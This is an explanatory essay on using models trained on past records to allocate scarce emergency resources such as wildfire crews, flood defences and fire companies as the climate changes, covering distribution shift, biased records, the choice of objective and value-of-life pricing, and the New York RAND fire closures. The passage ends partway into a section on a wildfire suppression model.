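# Allocating scarce emergency resources with models trained on a changing climate

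## What these systems decide and why past data can mislead them

Emergency services have to choose who gets help first when there is not enough for everyone. Many now use models fitted to past records to estimate where a fire will spread, how high a river will rise or how many ambulance calls a district will produce. These estimates guide where crews, vehicles, warnings and money go. The models depend on the future resembling the past, and a warming climate makes the two less alike.

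On 12 August 2026, the National Multi-Agency Coordinating Group (NMAC), which allocates firefighting resources among the regions of the United States, faced a typical decision. The country had 101 large uncontained fires that day. According to the group's meeting notes (NMAC, 2026), all 65 hotshot crews (the most skilled grade) and all 165 crews of the next grade were on assignment. The coordinators could not fill orders for 25 more crews of those two grades, and another 40 orders were pending. The group ranked the regions, with the Northwest first and Alaska last. Three crews moved, two to northern California, which ranked sixth, and one to the Southwest, which ranked seventh.

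NMAC recorded no reason for passing over the Northwest, which had 44 of the large fires while northern California had two. The committee was most likely looking ahead, since its analysts expected activity in northern California to increase. People ranked the regions and moved the crews, and researchers are now building software to propose such moves.

### Prediction, proposal, decision

These systems usually have three parts. A prediction model estimates what will happen. An allocation rule uses the estimates to propose where resources should go. A person or committee then accepts the proposal or makes a different decision.

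To minimise burned acres, the allocation rule needs two predictions for each fire, one with help and one without. Suppose one crew is free and two fires are burning. The model predicts that fire A will burn 10,000 acres without the crew and 9,500 with it, and that fire B will burn 2,000 acres without the crew and 200 with it. Fire A is far more dangerous, but the crew would save only 500 acres there and 1,800 at fire B, so the rule sends the crew to B.

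Falconer (2026), in *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response*, described a research system of this kind. Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington and his team predict how several fires would develop over two weeks under different levels of suppression, and a mathematical model then recommends a deployment. At NMAC, people still decide deployments. Under the *National Multi-Agency Coordinating Group Operating Plan* (2026), specialist coordinators recommend allocations and representatives of four agencies settle them by consensus, one proposal at a time. People also bring in facts that no model has. Jason Fallon, an intelligence chief at the U.S. Wildland Fire Service, gave Falconer the example of residents at the end of a road who have no vehicles and need help to evacuate.

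The scarce resources differ between services. Wildfire services run short of crews, aircraft and the teams that manage the biggest incidents. A flood forecast can reach millions of people at little cost, but the help that has to follow it is scarce. In Nigeria's Kogi State, the charity GiveDirectly used Google's river forecasts to send families cash before the water came, and in Adamawa State the UN's humanitarian office used them to trigger shelter preparation. Money and staff limited both efforts. Ambulance services run short of vehicles and crews, and the allocation rule has to determine where the idle ones should wait.

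Models are used most widely for prediction. Fallon described AI as ingrained in American wildfire monitoring and detection, but said of tools for deciding where crews go, "I don't think we know yet to what degree" they will help. Flood forecasting is further along. Google says its Flood Hub service reaches 2 billion people in more than 150 countries, and *Google uses news reports, AI to forecast flash flooding* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the company has added flash floods. The Czech hydrological service has connected Google's model to Delft-FEWS, a forecasting platform already used by many national agencies, according to Google Research's *The next chapter in flood resilience*. American emergency call centres are at an earlier stage. Holcomb's *SAFECOM and National Council of Statewide Interoperability Coordinators (NCSWIC) develop Artificial Intelligence* describes them as introducing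 AI gradually, as decision support for short-staffed centres.

### How the United States declares a shortage

NMAC uses a National Preparedness Level from 1 to 5 to show how stretched the country is. *Objectives, Policy and Scope of Operation*, the National Interagency Fire Center's 2026 standards, defines Level 1 as regions coping with little or no national support. At Level 5, national resources are fully committed, and even quiet regions are close to the minimum they hold back for their own new fires.

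NMAC takes more control as the level rises. It takes over assigning the two most skilled grades of crew at Level 3 and every crew at Level 4. At Level 5 it may direct all suppression resources and call in soldiers or foreign firefighters. Under a July memo, NMAC's *Management of Suppression Resources at National Preparedness Level 5* (2026), a region had to consult the national crew coordinator before committing any crew that had just finished its rest days, even to a new fire, and the coordinators could take the reserves that regions had held back.

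No formula sets the national preparedness level. FEMA's *Daily Ops Briefing* (2026) uses 60% of national firefighting resources committed as shorthand for Level 4 and 80% for Level 5, but the official standards contain no such cut-offs. In *High-severity wildfire potential*, Cullen, Axe and Podschwit (2020) tried to infer the implicit rule from the daily levels of the 2007 to 2013 fire seasons. A statistical model using weather, fire activity and crew commitments accounted for about 82% of the variation in the national level, while weather alone accounted for 47%. When they fitted the weather-only model on three of the years and tested it on the other four, it did no better on average than guessing the long-run mean.

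The Northwest never reached Level 5 during the seven years in the same study, so a model fitted to those records would have had no example of such a day. The Northwest was at Level 5 when NMAC met on 12 August 2026, and NMAC (2026) still listed it there two weeks later. The country as a whole spent 48 days at that level. NMAC's *National Preparedness Level 5, Day 25* (2026), dated 11 August, called resources "critically low", and My Radio Place's *National Preparedness Level Drops from 5 to 4* reported that the national level dropped to 4 on 4 September.

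### Two ways the past stops fitting

A process is stationary if its probabilities stay the same over time, and non-stationary if they change. A roulette wheel is stationary, so last year's spins are as good a guide to tonight as last week's. The American fire season is non-stationary. Shah (2026) reported in *The U.S. Is Now At Its Worst Level of Wildfire Preparedness* that it has lengthened from about four months to six or eight in some areas.

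A single bad year is weaker evidence of a changing climate than a trend of that kind, because record years also occur by chance in an unchanging climate. For example, wildfires had burned 7.3 million acres by 18 August 2026, the most by that date since daily records began in 1994 (Rahim, 2026, *Firefighting resources are ‘critically low’ in record fire year*), but that record alone can't distinguish a changing climate from chance.

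For a model that estimates an outcome *y* (say, acres burned) from conditions *x* (heat, wind, dryness), the change can enter in two places. The probability of seeing a given pair is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x),

where P(x) describes how often each set of conditions occurs and P(y | x) describes what follows from them. Input shift, also called covariate shift, is a change in P(x): the model meets conditions unlike those in its training data. Relationship shift, also called concept drift, is a change in P(y | x): the same conditions now lead to different outcomes.

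Large fires broke out in New Mexico in early August 2026, which NIFC (2026) called very unusual and linked to a weak monsoon. The dry weather was an example of input shift, because a model trained on ordinary, rainy Augusts would have few dry ones in its data. Its predictions might still be accurate if it had learned the effect of dryness correctly from other months. Otherwise it would have to extrapolate, or predict for conditions outside the range of its data.

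Relationship shift can occur when part of a river's catchment has been paved over since the model's training period. The same fifty millimetres of rain now sends more runoff into the river, which rises higher than the model predicts. This kind of shift can happen without any change in climate. Rahim reported that the Trump administration fired 3,400 Forest Service employees in 2025. Former firefighters argue that the service lost its most experienced managers, while officials say they spared frontline firefighters and the workforce is adequate. If the critics are right, the same weather in the same forest now leads to larger fires than it did in the training data.

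By the end of August 2026, the burned area was 166% of the ten-year average and the number of fires was 126%, according to NIFC, so the area burned per fire was about a third above normal. Either drier fuel or fewer firefighting resources per fire would explain this increase, and season totals cannot separate the two effects.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Two measures describe how well a model flags events. Recall is the share of real events that it flagged. Precision is the share of its flags that were real events. Suppose a flood service makes 1,000 forecasts and a flood follows 50 of them:

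| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is 40/50, or 80%, and precision is 40/80, or 50%. The model is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, but a model that never flags anything would be too, which makes plain accuracy close to useless for rare events.

If the climate changes so that floods become twice as common and the model's skill stays the same, it still catches 80% of floods and raises a false alarm on about 4% of quiet occasions. That means it catches 80 of 100 floods and raises about 38 false alarms on the 900 quiet occasions. Missed floods double from 10 to 20, and a service with staff for 80 responses faces about 118. Precision still rises from 50% to 68%, so the model seems to have improved on that measure.

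Both measures also depend on someone having recorded the event. Google trained its flash-flood model on news reports, and some floods never make the news. Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* reports that a manual audit of 100 alerts per continent found that many apparent false alarms were real floods. If 10 of the 40 false alarms in the table were also real floods, true precision would be 50/80, or about 63%. Recall is harder to correct, because unreported floods that the model also missed appear in neither the news reports nor the alerts.

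### A 1% flood over thirty years

Engineers size flood defences by annual exceedance probability, the chance that a flow passes a given level in any one year. The U.S. Geological Survey discourages the older name for a flood with a 1% probability, the "100-year flood", because it causes confusion (PropertyCasualty360, *The Truth about 100-Year Floods*, 2017). Two such floods can come in consecutive years.

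If the probability is *p* every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in *n* years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 30 years, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26% for p = 0.01, the figure FEMA's *What Are Flood Maps?* gives, and 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45% for p = 0.02. If the annual probability rises steadily from 1% to 2% over the 30 years, the chance is about 36%.

If a town built its levee for a flow that had a 1% chance of being exceeded each year, and that chance has since risen to 2%, the chance of at least one flood over the levee during a thirty-year mortgage is about 45%, up from the 26% residents were told. To get back to 26%, the town would have to build for the higher flow that now has a 1% annual chance. The expected number of floods over the levee in thirty years rises proportionally more, from 0.3 to 0.6, so a recovery fund based on expected losses needs twice the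 money.

The town would be slow to see any of this in its own records. The chance of thirty years without such a flood is 74% if the annual risk is 1%, and 55% if it is 2%. Thirty years of records without one are therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure, which is one reason hydrologists still dispute whether planners should assume stationarity.

### Records that earlier decisions shaped

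Even in an unchanging climate, the records would be flawed because they show what happened after emergency services acted. Fires are easiest to put out in the first few hours, as Shah noted, and Dan Carroll, a former Minnesota firefighter, told Rahim that shortages let fires grow larger and harder to control. The size of a past fire therefore depends on the emergency response as well as the weather and the forest, and the record does not show how the fire would have spread without that response.

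Two identical valleys might each have 20 fires a year that would grow large without crews. Crews stationed in the first valley stop 15 of them, leaving 5. The second valley has no crews, so all 20 grow large. A model trained on fire sizes without data on crews rates the second valley four times as dangerous, and the allocation rule moves the crews there. The next year the first valley has 20 large fires and the second has 5. The total is still 25, and retraining the model would move the crews back. Adding crew numbers to the data only partly solves the problem, because commanders send the most crews to the worst fires, which can make crews look harmful in the raw figures.

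Acting on a good forecast can also make the forecast look wrong. ABC News' *Busy wildfire season tests US fire bosses as they juggle resources* (2026) reported that in July 2026 federal fire managers were moving firefighters, engines and aircraft into high-risk areas before any fire started. When that works, an analyst later finds only a small fire in a place the model had flagged as dangerous. If the analyst ignores the early deployment, the forecast counts as a false alarm and lowers the model's measured precision.

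Weeks of severe shortage show what fires do without help, but they tend to coincide with the most dangerous weather, so the fires that went without crews were not typical. Order records can also mislead. NMAC's *Availability of Interagency CIMTs at PL 5* (2026) reported that no order for a complex incident management team, the group of at least 24 specialists that runs the response to a major fire, had gone unfilled by 14 August, although some teams had arrived later than requested. A database that recorded only whether orders were filled would show perfect service despite these delays. Records for other resources, by contrast, can overstate need. Under the NIFC standards, coordinators return an order they cannot fill within 48 hours, and a region that still needs the crew has to apply again under a new number, so one need can be recorded as two.

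## Choosing what to minimise: money, damage or deaths

Before anyone fits a model, an agency has to choose the objective, which is the quantity its allocation rule will minimise or maximise. Better forecasts cannot correct a bad choice of objective. For example, a rule that minimises burned acres will send a crew to save 1,800 acres of grass rather than 500 acres that contain a hospital.

Agency spending is the easiest objective to measure, but a rule that minimised spending alone would never send anyone. Property damage is in dollars too, and it leaves out people who own little. Area burned, a common objective in research on assigning wildfire crews, treats a hectare of scrub like a hectare of houses. Deaths are what most people care about most, but they are rare and hard to predict for a single fire or flood. A weighted sum puts several of these on one scale:

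total loss = spending + damage + *v* × deaths

Here *v* is the price in dollars assigned to each death. Setting *v* to zero gives a rule based only on money, and making it very large gives a rule that prioritises preventing deaths. An agency that leaves deaths out of its formula is in effect setting *v* to zero.

### Cost plus net value change

Wildfire economists have a standard rule, called cost plus net value change, for how much protection to buy. The cost is what a fire agency spends preparing for fires and fighting them. The net value change is the damage that fires do minus any good they do, such as clearing undergrowth that would feed a worse fire later. Under this rule, the agency should pick the level of protection that minimises the sum of the two.

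Suppose a region is deciding how many crews to hire for the season, at $1 million each:

| Crews | Cost | Expected net damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0m | $20m | $20m |
| 1 | $1m | $12m | $13m |
| 2 | $2m | $8m | $10m |
| 3 | $3m | $6m | $9m |
| 4 | $4m | $5.5m | $9.5m |

The region should hire three crews, because the third costs $1 million and prevents $2 million of damage, while the fourth costs the same and prevents only half a million. Under the same rule, it can also be better to leave a fire alone. A lightning fire in remote forest that would do $1 million of damage and $1.5 million of good has a net value change of minus $0.5 million, so any money spent putting it out is wasted.

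Analysts could include deaths in the net value change, but they have mostly counted things with a market price, such as timber and buildings. Agencies usually handle safety through a separate principle. American federal fire policy, for example, puts the safety of firefighters and the public first. That principle can guide a commander whose crew is in danger, but it doesn't help a budget office decide how many crews to hire. If the fourth crew would also reduce expected deaths by 0.1 a year, and the region valued a life at $14 million, this would add $1.4 million to the crew's value, raising its total value to $1.9 million, and the region should hire it.

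The damage column comes from past seasons. If a warmer climate more than doubled every figure in it, the fourth crew would prevent more in property damage than it costs. Planners who kept using the old column would still hire three crews, believing that this minimised losses.

### Benefit-cost tests for floods

Flood agencies do a similar calculation but express it as a ratio. They add up the damage that a levee or buyout should prevent over its life, convert future savings into today's money and divide the total by the project's cost. Congress required this comparison of benefits and costs in the Flood Control Act of 1936, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF, 2023). FEMA, the federal disaster agency, funds a mitigation project only if the ratio is at least 1.0 (FEMA, *Benefit-Cost Analysis*).

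The conversion into today's money depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of waiting. In April 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) withdrew a recent revision of its guidance and so raised the rate from 3.1% to 7%. *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects*, from the floodplain managers' association (ASFPM), explains that the higher rate applies to every project that FEMA had not awarded by 8 April. The 7% rate was still in force a year later, according to Tidal Basin (2026), a consultancy that advises applicants.

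A levee that costs $20 million and prevents $1 million of damage a year for fifty years passes a benefit-cost test at a discount rate of 3.1% but fails at 7%. Its benefits are worth $25.2 million today at the lower rate, a benefit-cost ratio of 1.26, and $13.8 million at the higher rate, a ratio of 0.69.

A high discount rate also shrinks the part of the benefit that climate change adds, because that part arrives late. Suppose a levee would prevent a $100 million flood whose annual chance rises steadily from 1% to 2% over thirty years. An analyst who assumed a constant 1% would leave out about $15.5 million in expected damage over the period. That damage is worth about $8.5 million today at a 3.1% rate and $4.4 million at 7%. So at a high rate, even a perfect forecast of changing flood risk would add little to the benefit a town could claim in its application.

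The Army Corps of Engineers builds most large federal flood defences. Its older rule required planners to recommend the plan with the greatest net benefit to the national economy. ASFPM describes newer procedures that weigh economic, social and environmental benefits without ranking them. Those procedures were still in the federal code on 10 February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes regulations. Two weeks later the Army announced an initiative to prioritise "high-benefit" water projects, as summarised by the environmental consultancy ESA (2026). Which projects qualify will depend on whose benefits the Corps counts.

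The Corps also has more approved projects than money, so the executive branch selects among them again when it prepares the budget. It has chosen construction projects mainly by their benefit-cost ratio at a 7% discount rate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*. GAO's 2010 audit *Army Corps of Engineers* found that the Corps's performance measures made projects in certain parts of the country more likely to be included in the budget request.

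The Corps and FEMA treat deaths differently. In eight flood studies reviewed by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, the Corps counted avoided flood damage in dollars and analysed health and safety separately. It typically recommended the plan with the greatest net benefit. The Corps also considers risk to human life when it sets budget priorities, but separately from the benefit-cost ratio. FEMA puts a dollar value on avoided deaths and includes it in its *Standard Economic Value Methodology Report* (2023). In 2009 it valued each avoided death at $5.8 million and each avoided hospital admission at about $1.1 million, according to Tidal Basin's *Proper Benefit Cost Analysis Key in Mitigation Grant Application*.

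The choice of what to minimise matters most for measures that save people but not buildings. A flood siren that prevents 0.1 expected deaths a year but no property damage has no benefit in a property-only test. If each death prevented is valued at $14 million, the siren is worth $1.4 million a year.

### The value of a statistical life

FEMA and other agencies price a death at the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, then scale that amount up to one death prevented. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million.

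That is the Department of Transportation's (DOT) current official figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, given in the version of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) effective from 20 March 2026. The method goes back to DOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), which set the value at $9.1 million for 2012. The department has since adjusted it for prices and real incomes. Not all agencies use the same value. For 2015, FEMA used $6.6 million, while DOT's table lists $9.6 million.

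Now suppose one crew is free and two fires are burning. At fire A the crew would save $40 million of property and 0.05 expected deaths. At fire B it would save $6 million and 1.5 expected deaths. The total benefit of sending the crew depends on the value of a life:

| Value of a life | Fire A | Fire B | Crew goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (damage alone) | $40.00m | $6.0m | A |
| $13m | $40.65m | $25.5m | A |
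| $14.2m (DOT, 2025) | $40.71m | $27.3m | A |
| $25m | $41.25m | $43.5m | B |

The choice changes where the two totals are equal, at 40 + 0.05*v* = 6 + 1.5*v*, which gives *v* = 34/1.45, or about $23.4 million. A commander who sends the crew to B acts as if a life were worth at least that much. Under a lives-first rule, which compares deaths and uses property only to break ties, the crew goes to B regardless of *v*.

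Many people will find choosing A shocking, but there is a serious argument for it. If the government can save a life for $14.2 million through road safety, the extra $34 million of property saved at A would be enough to save more than two lives on the roads, which is more than the 1.45 lost by neglecting B. However, the $34 million belongs to homeowners and insurers near fire A, and none of it will reach the road-safety budget, so no lives saved elsewhere will offset the deaths at B.

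Using the official $14.2 million figure here is also a problem, because it comes from what people pay to avoid very small risks. If thirty people live in the path of fire B, 1.5 expected deaths means a 5% chance of death for each of them, five hundred times the risk in the example of the 10,000. People facing that much danger would generally give up far more per unit of risk, often everything they have. The figure was built for road barriers and car standards, and applying it to a village in front of a fire is an extrapolation.

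The lives-first rule also has a flaw. If the crew could prevent 0.050 deaths at A and 0.051 at B, the rule would choose B, giving up $34 million of property to prevent an additional 0.001 expected deaths, or $34 billion per life. No model is accurate enough to distinguish 0.050 from 0.051, so a practical version would put lives first only when the difference in predicted deaths is larger than the prediction error.

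Prediction errors can also change the decision under the weighted sum. With a life valued at $14.2 million, the crew goes to A if the model predicts 1.5 deaths at B, and to B if it predicts 2.5. A model trained on slower fires could easily be wrong by that much in a hotter, drier season. The lives-first rule sends the crew to the same fire in both cases, which is a reason to prefer it when predictions of deaths are rough but differ widely between the fires.

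Governments can also leave lives saved out of the calculation. Zhang (2026), in *EPA Will No Longer Consider Lives Saved in Pollution Rules*, reported in January for the left-leaning outlet Truthout that the Environmental Protection Agency would do this for pollution rules and consider only the cost to business.

### Do property-based tests favour rich areas?

A levee around 100 houses worth $500,000 each protects $50 million of property, while one around 200 houses worth $150,000 each protects $30 million. If the two levees cost the same, the first protects more property per dollar but half as many families.

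Headwaters Economics, a research group that helps rural towns apply for federal money, gives the example of Richwood, West Virginia. The town has 2,100 people, more than 30% of them below the poverty level. For fifty years it sought flood funding from the Corps, the Department of Agriculture and FEMA, but its low property values kept the benefit-cost ratio too low every time. In 2016 nine inches of rain fell in a day, destroying 100 homes and damaging 80. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, after a record flood in 2008, the Corps approved funding for the east bank, which has high property values and a Quaker Oats plant, but not for the poorer west bank.

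Defenders of the test argue that it is efficient. *A Place Worth Protecting*, McGee's law review article on FEMA's programmes, discusses this argument alongside the objection about wealth. A dollar of prevented damage is a dollar saved, whoever owns the house. If a government wants to help poor families, it can give them money directly, and it will have more to give if it has not spent its flood budget on less productive levees. The argument is sound if the government makes those payments, but Richwood got neither a flood project nor compensation.

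Another reply is that the test only screens projects. FEMA says it uses the ratio to decide which projects are eligible, then tries to follow the priorities of the states and tribes that apply. That answers the complaint that FEMA ranks projects by property value, but it does not help a town whose project fails the test. The Corps's budget process does rank projects by the ratio.

A third approach is to change the sum. In 2024 FEMA began multiplying the value of buildings in poorer areas, using a formula it published in FEMA's *Distributional Weights Methodology Report* (2024):

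weight = (national median income / local median income)^1.4

The exponent describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value to a person as their income rises. One part of Dearborn Heights, Michigan, has a median household income of $53,611, compared with $75,149 nationally. Its weight is 1.6, so a building worth $200,000 there counts as $320,000. At an income of $30,000 the weight is 3.6. FEMA never lets the weight fall below 1.0, so it never discounts damage in richer areas, and it caps the weight at 3.7. Without the cap, the area with the lowest recorded income, $2,579, would have had a weight of 112. Equitable Growth (2025), a think tank, argues that the method is well established and that analysts could use it far more often than they do.

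The weights could send the crew to fire B, which no official value of a life could do on its own. If the property at B belongs to people in an area with a median income of $30,000, and the property at A does not qualify for a weight, the $6 million at B counts as $21.6 million. Adding 1.5 deaths at $14.2 million each brings the total for B to $42.9 million, against $40.71 million for A, so the crew goes to B.

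Even so, the weights are a modest correction. In FEMA's example, a project that costs $775,411 and protects one $200,000 building has a benefit-cost ratio of 0.26 without a weight and 0.95 with the maximum weight. Even in the poorest neighbourhood in the country, the project would need some other benefit to pass. FEMA also relied on the 2023 revision of the budget office's guidance, which the office withdrew in April 2025 when it restored the 7% rate.

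Charlotte-Mecklenburg County in North Carolina moved away from measuring flood harm in dollars in 2012. Headwaters Economics describes a scoring system that gives points for how high water reaches in a house, whether it reaches parked cars and whether ambulances can get through, so a renter with a flooded car counts. Someone still has to decide how many points a blocked ambulance is worth against a flooded kitchen, but residents can argue about those points more easily than about dollar values.

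### The New York City-RAND fire project

Pricing deaths requires a rough estimate of how many deaths a decision will cause. For most of the history of emergency planning nobody could make that estimate, so planners used a measurable proxy instead. In the best-known case, New York City in the 1970s, they used response time.

*Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) gives an insider's account, as Peter Kolesar was one of the modellers. Fire alarms in the city rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the number of firefighters hardly changed. Some companies (a company is one engine or ladder truck and its crew) answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, nearly one an hour. In 1968 the city brought in the RAND Corporation, until then mainly a military research organisation, to help.

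The researchers wanted to know how many fire companies the city needed and where to put them. They slept in firehouses, sat with dispatchers and spent months cleaning five years of previously unanalysed alarm records. The data still weren't good enough to estimate how many lives and buildings each arrangement would save. Thomson (2012), in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*, quotes the team's 1975 explanation that they presumed faster response would mean fewer deaths and less damage, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown".

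To predict response times, they needed a link between the number of companies and the distance each one travels. Kolesar wondered aloud whether there was a simple general law, and the project's leader, Edward Blum, replied at once that distance falls with the square root of the number of companies. If *n* companies share an area *A*, each covers a patch of size *A*/*n*. The width of a patch is the square root of its area, and the average trip is some fraction of the width, so

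average distance ≈ *k* × √(*A*/*n*)

where *k* is a constant that depends on the layout of the streets. Kolesar and Blum then showed that the law still holds approximately if *n* is the average number of companies free to respond, which is what matters in a busy city.

Suppose nine fire companies cover 36 square miles. If all nine are usually free, closing one increases the average travel distance by 6%. If fires keep five of them busy, closing one leaves three free instead of four, and the distance rises by 15%. The harm done by a closure therefore depends heavily on how busy the remaining companies will be, and a planner who underestimates future alarms will underestimate that harm.

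The team also used stopwatches to measure how fast fire engines travelled, though some of the watches fell off the trucks without explanation. In 1972, when alarms had dipped a little and the budget was tight, the city used the analysis to help close six companies and permanently move seven others. In its entry for a management-science prize in 1974, the team estimated savings of $5 million a year, on an operating budget of $375 million. The research cost the city about $500,000 a year, less than it cost to run a single fire company.

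Then the city ran out of money, and the mayor's office asked for more closures. By 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and disbanded ten of the companies. The firefighters' union and the neighbourhoods sued and lost, partly because the analysis was strong, according to Green and Kolesar. The modellers had also found far too few firefighters on duty in the evening, when fires peaked, but the union defeated every plan to change the shifts.

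#### Why the proxy pointed at the busiest neighbourhoods

The team looked for places with good response times, where the city could close a fire company and still leave residents as well served as people in other areas of similar hazard. Thomson objects that response times were good in those places because the city had put extra companies there to deal with the most fires.

Two hypothetical districts each cover nine square miles. The first has nine companies and 900 serious fires a year, and the second has four companies and 100 fires. With *k* set to 1 for simplicity, the average distance is 1 mile in the first and 1.5 miles in the second. Closing a company raises the distance to 1.06 miles in the first district or 1.73 in the second. A planner who wants to even out response times will close a company in the first district. But that would add about 55 miles a year across the district's 900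 fires, while a closure in the second would add about 23 miles across its 100 fires. A planner who wants to minimise the total distance to actual fires will therefore close a company in the second district.

The RAND group knew about this conflict. In 1976 one of its members, Kenneth Rider, published a model with a setting that managers could adjust between the lowest average response time citywide and equal response times everywhere. Choosing the setting is a value judgement, and residents can't tell which setting a city chose if it reports only its average response time. Decades later, Thomson found the same pattern in New York, where 21 of the 26 closures that the city carried out in 2003 or proposed in 2011 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

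#### Did the cuts feed the fires?

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who studied the closures for years, went much further. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017), an excerpt from their 1998 book, they write that the cuts RAND recommended "triggered an epidemic of building fires". They argue that fire spreads through a neighbourhood like a disease, because a late response lets a fire destroy a whole building, families leave, landlords abandon the buildings next door, and those burn too. According to Thomson, they also objected that the team had checked its formulas only against its own simulation, and that almost every real measure of firefighting got worse after the cuts. The journalist Joe Flood made a similar case in *The Fires*, accusing the fire chief, John O'Hagan, of using faulty RAND studies to strip poor neighbourhoods of protection.

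The modellers answered the Wallaces in the journal *Management Science* in 1980. A more detailed rebuttal, aimed at Flood, comes from Wolfe, in *The Fires..." by Joe Flood*. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe knew the chief well and defends him throughout, but much of her case rests on figures that anyone can check. She argues that:

- Of the twelve busy companies at the centre of Flood's story, the city disbanded seven and redeployed five, all but one of those within three-quarters of a mile.
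- The city cut its fire department workforce by 19% in the fiscal crisis but its companies by only 7%.
- Deaths peaked at 310 in 1970, when the department had more firefighters than ever. In 1975, with about 2,800 fewer, 245 people died.
- The Wallaces projected 340 deaths for 1976, and 289 people died.

Wolfe cites a study showing that deaths per building fire fell slightly, from 0.0061 in 1958–71 to 0.0054 in 1972–78. These figures count against the claim that the cuts made the city far deadlier. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the cuts caused more fires, because thousands of extra fires in half-empty buildings would also have lowered deaths per fire. Her report that the Bronx gained ten fire companies and lost five is also weak evidence about the cuts, because her period starts in 1965 and so includes companies that the city opened in the late 1960s, before the cuts.

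The rise began before the cuts. Alarms had already gone from 69,000 in 1956 to 240,000 in 1969, according to a White House memo that the Wallaces reprint, and the first closures based on the analysis came in 1972. Building fires peaked at 56,810 in 1976 and fell to 44,670 in 1978, although the closed companies had not come back. That could mean that the closures had never been the main cause, or that the worst-hit blocks had little left to burn.

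Comparing neighbourhoods that lost fire companies with those that did not would not settle it either, because the city took companies from the places with the most fires, and those places were in decline for many other reasons. It is fair to conclude that the proxy helped steer cuts towards the neighbourhoods that burned the most and that this probably did some harm, but nobody has shown how much.

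Demand in New York shifted for social reasons. Landlords were abandoning buildings, jobs and middle-class families were leaving, and poor neighbourhoods were losing other services. How many of the fires were deliberate is still disputed. A senior fire officer estimated in 1977 that 25–40% of building fires were, while the Wallaces say that proven arson was never more than a small share of alarms. As under a changing climate, past demand was a poor guide to future demand. Yet the RAND firehouse-siting model, which played a central part in the later closures, weighted each street alarm box by how often people had used it in the past. If the Wallaces are even partly right, closing a company changed how often nearby boxes would be used, making those records out of date.

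### New Haven, 1990

Arthur Swersey, another member of the RAND team, faced the same question in a smaller city and reached a different answer. In December 1990 New Haven, Connecticut, a city of about 130,000 people with a shrinking budget, asked him whether it could safely close a fire company. *Improving Fire Department Productivity* (Swersey, Goldring and Geyer, 1993) describes what followed. The account comes from the people who designed and ran the plan, including Earl Geyer, the city's fire chief.

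They first did what the city had asked. Closing Engine 9 would save $750,000 a year and add less than five seconds to the average response time across the city. They called that average misleading because it includes people who live far from Engine 9. In the affected area, the nearest engine would take about 45 seconds longer to reach an average of two serious fires a year.

Then they looked at New Haven's medical units, which the original question had left out. Building fires had fallen from 503 in 1983 to 262 in 1990, while medical calls had risen from about 10,000 to 16,000. The busiest fire company was out on calls only 4.5% of the time, and each medical unit about 15%. The medical crews were already trained as firefighters, so if a medical crew of two shared a station with a fire crew and joined it for fires, the city could provide both services with fewer people. Far more lives were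 also at stake in medical calls. In 1990 three people died in fires in the city, while medical crews arrived at almost 100 cases where the patient was already dead.

The fire union opposed the plan and proposed closing a company instead. The city adopted the plan in September 1991 and gave two engine crews on the outskirts medical equipment so they could answer nearby calls. The estimated effects were savings of $1.4 million a year (about 10% of the firefighting budget), faster medical response and a small loss of fire protection.

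New Haven had idle crews, which New York's busiest districts did not, so the result shows what a city can do with slack and does not show that New York missed an easy answer. The medical gains are also estimates from a queuing model and not measurements taken after the change. They look different depending on how one averages them:

| Average medical travel time | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
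| Weighted by land area | 3.24 min | 2.65 min | −35 seconds |
| Highest-priority calls | 2.96 min | 2.66 min | −18 seconds |
| Heart cases | 3.01 min | 2.74 min | −16 seconds |
| All medical calls | 2.80 min | 2.69 min | −7 seconds |

The paper emphasises the first row, which gives an empty acre the same weight as a crowded one. The improvement for the average caller is a fifth as large. The outlying districts gained the most, between one and nearly three minutes, but had relatively few calls. The rows for urgent calls are a better guide to saving lives. They still show a gain of 16 to 18 seconds alongside the savings, though the number of deaths this prevents depends on how survival falls with each minute of delay.

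## Wildfire: predicting growth and assigning crews

New York's planners had to assume that faster response saved lives and buildings, because they could not tell from their records how much it helped. Software that assigns wildfire crews has the same problem. It needs an estimate of how much an extra crew would slow each fire, but nobody can observe the same fire both with and without that crew.

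Boussioux, Jacquillat and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression*, estimate this effect from American fire records and pass the estimate to an optimiser that proposes where each crew should go.

### The fire records

American agencies regularly report the size, behaviour and staffing of large fires. The team combined these reports with data on weather, terrain and vegetation and with Google DeepMind's numerical summaries of satellite images. Each row of the table is a fire-day, which covers one fire on one day, and the task is to predict how many acres the fire adds by the next day. The table holds 8,336 fire-days from 2015 to 2024, excluding 2019 because its records were inconsistent. The median fire-day added 258 acres, while the mean was 683 because a few fire-days added far more than the rest.

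Before fitting the model, the team dropped every day without growth, because a zero in the reports is ambiguous, and cut each fire's record at the first such day. It also dropped sequences of seven days or more, and all days on which a fire grew by more than 4,000 acres. Because the model never trains on days when crews stop a fire completely, which are their best results, it will tend to understate what crews achieve.

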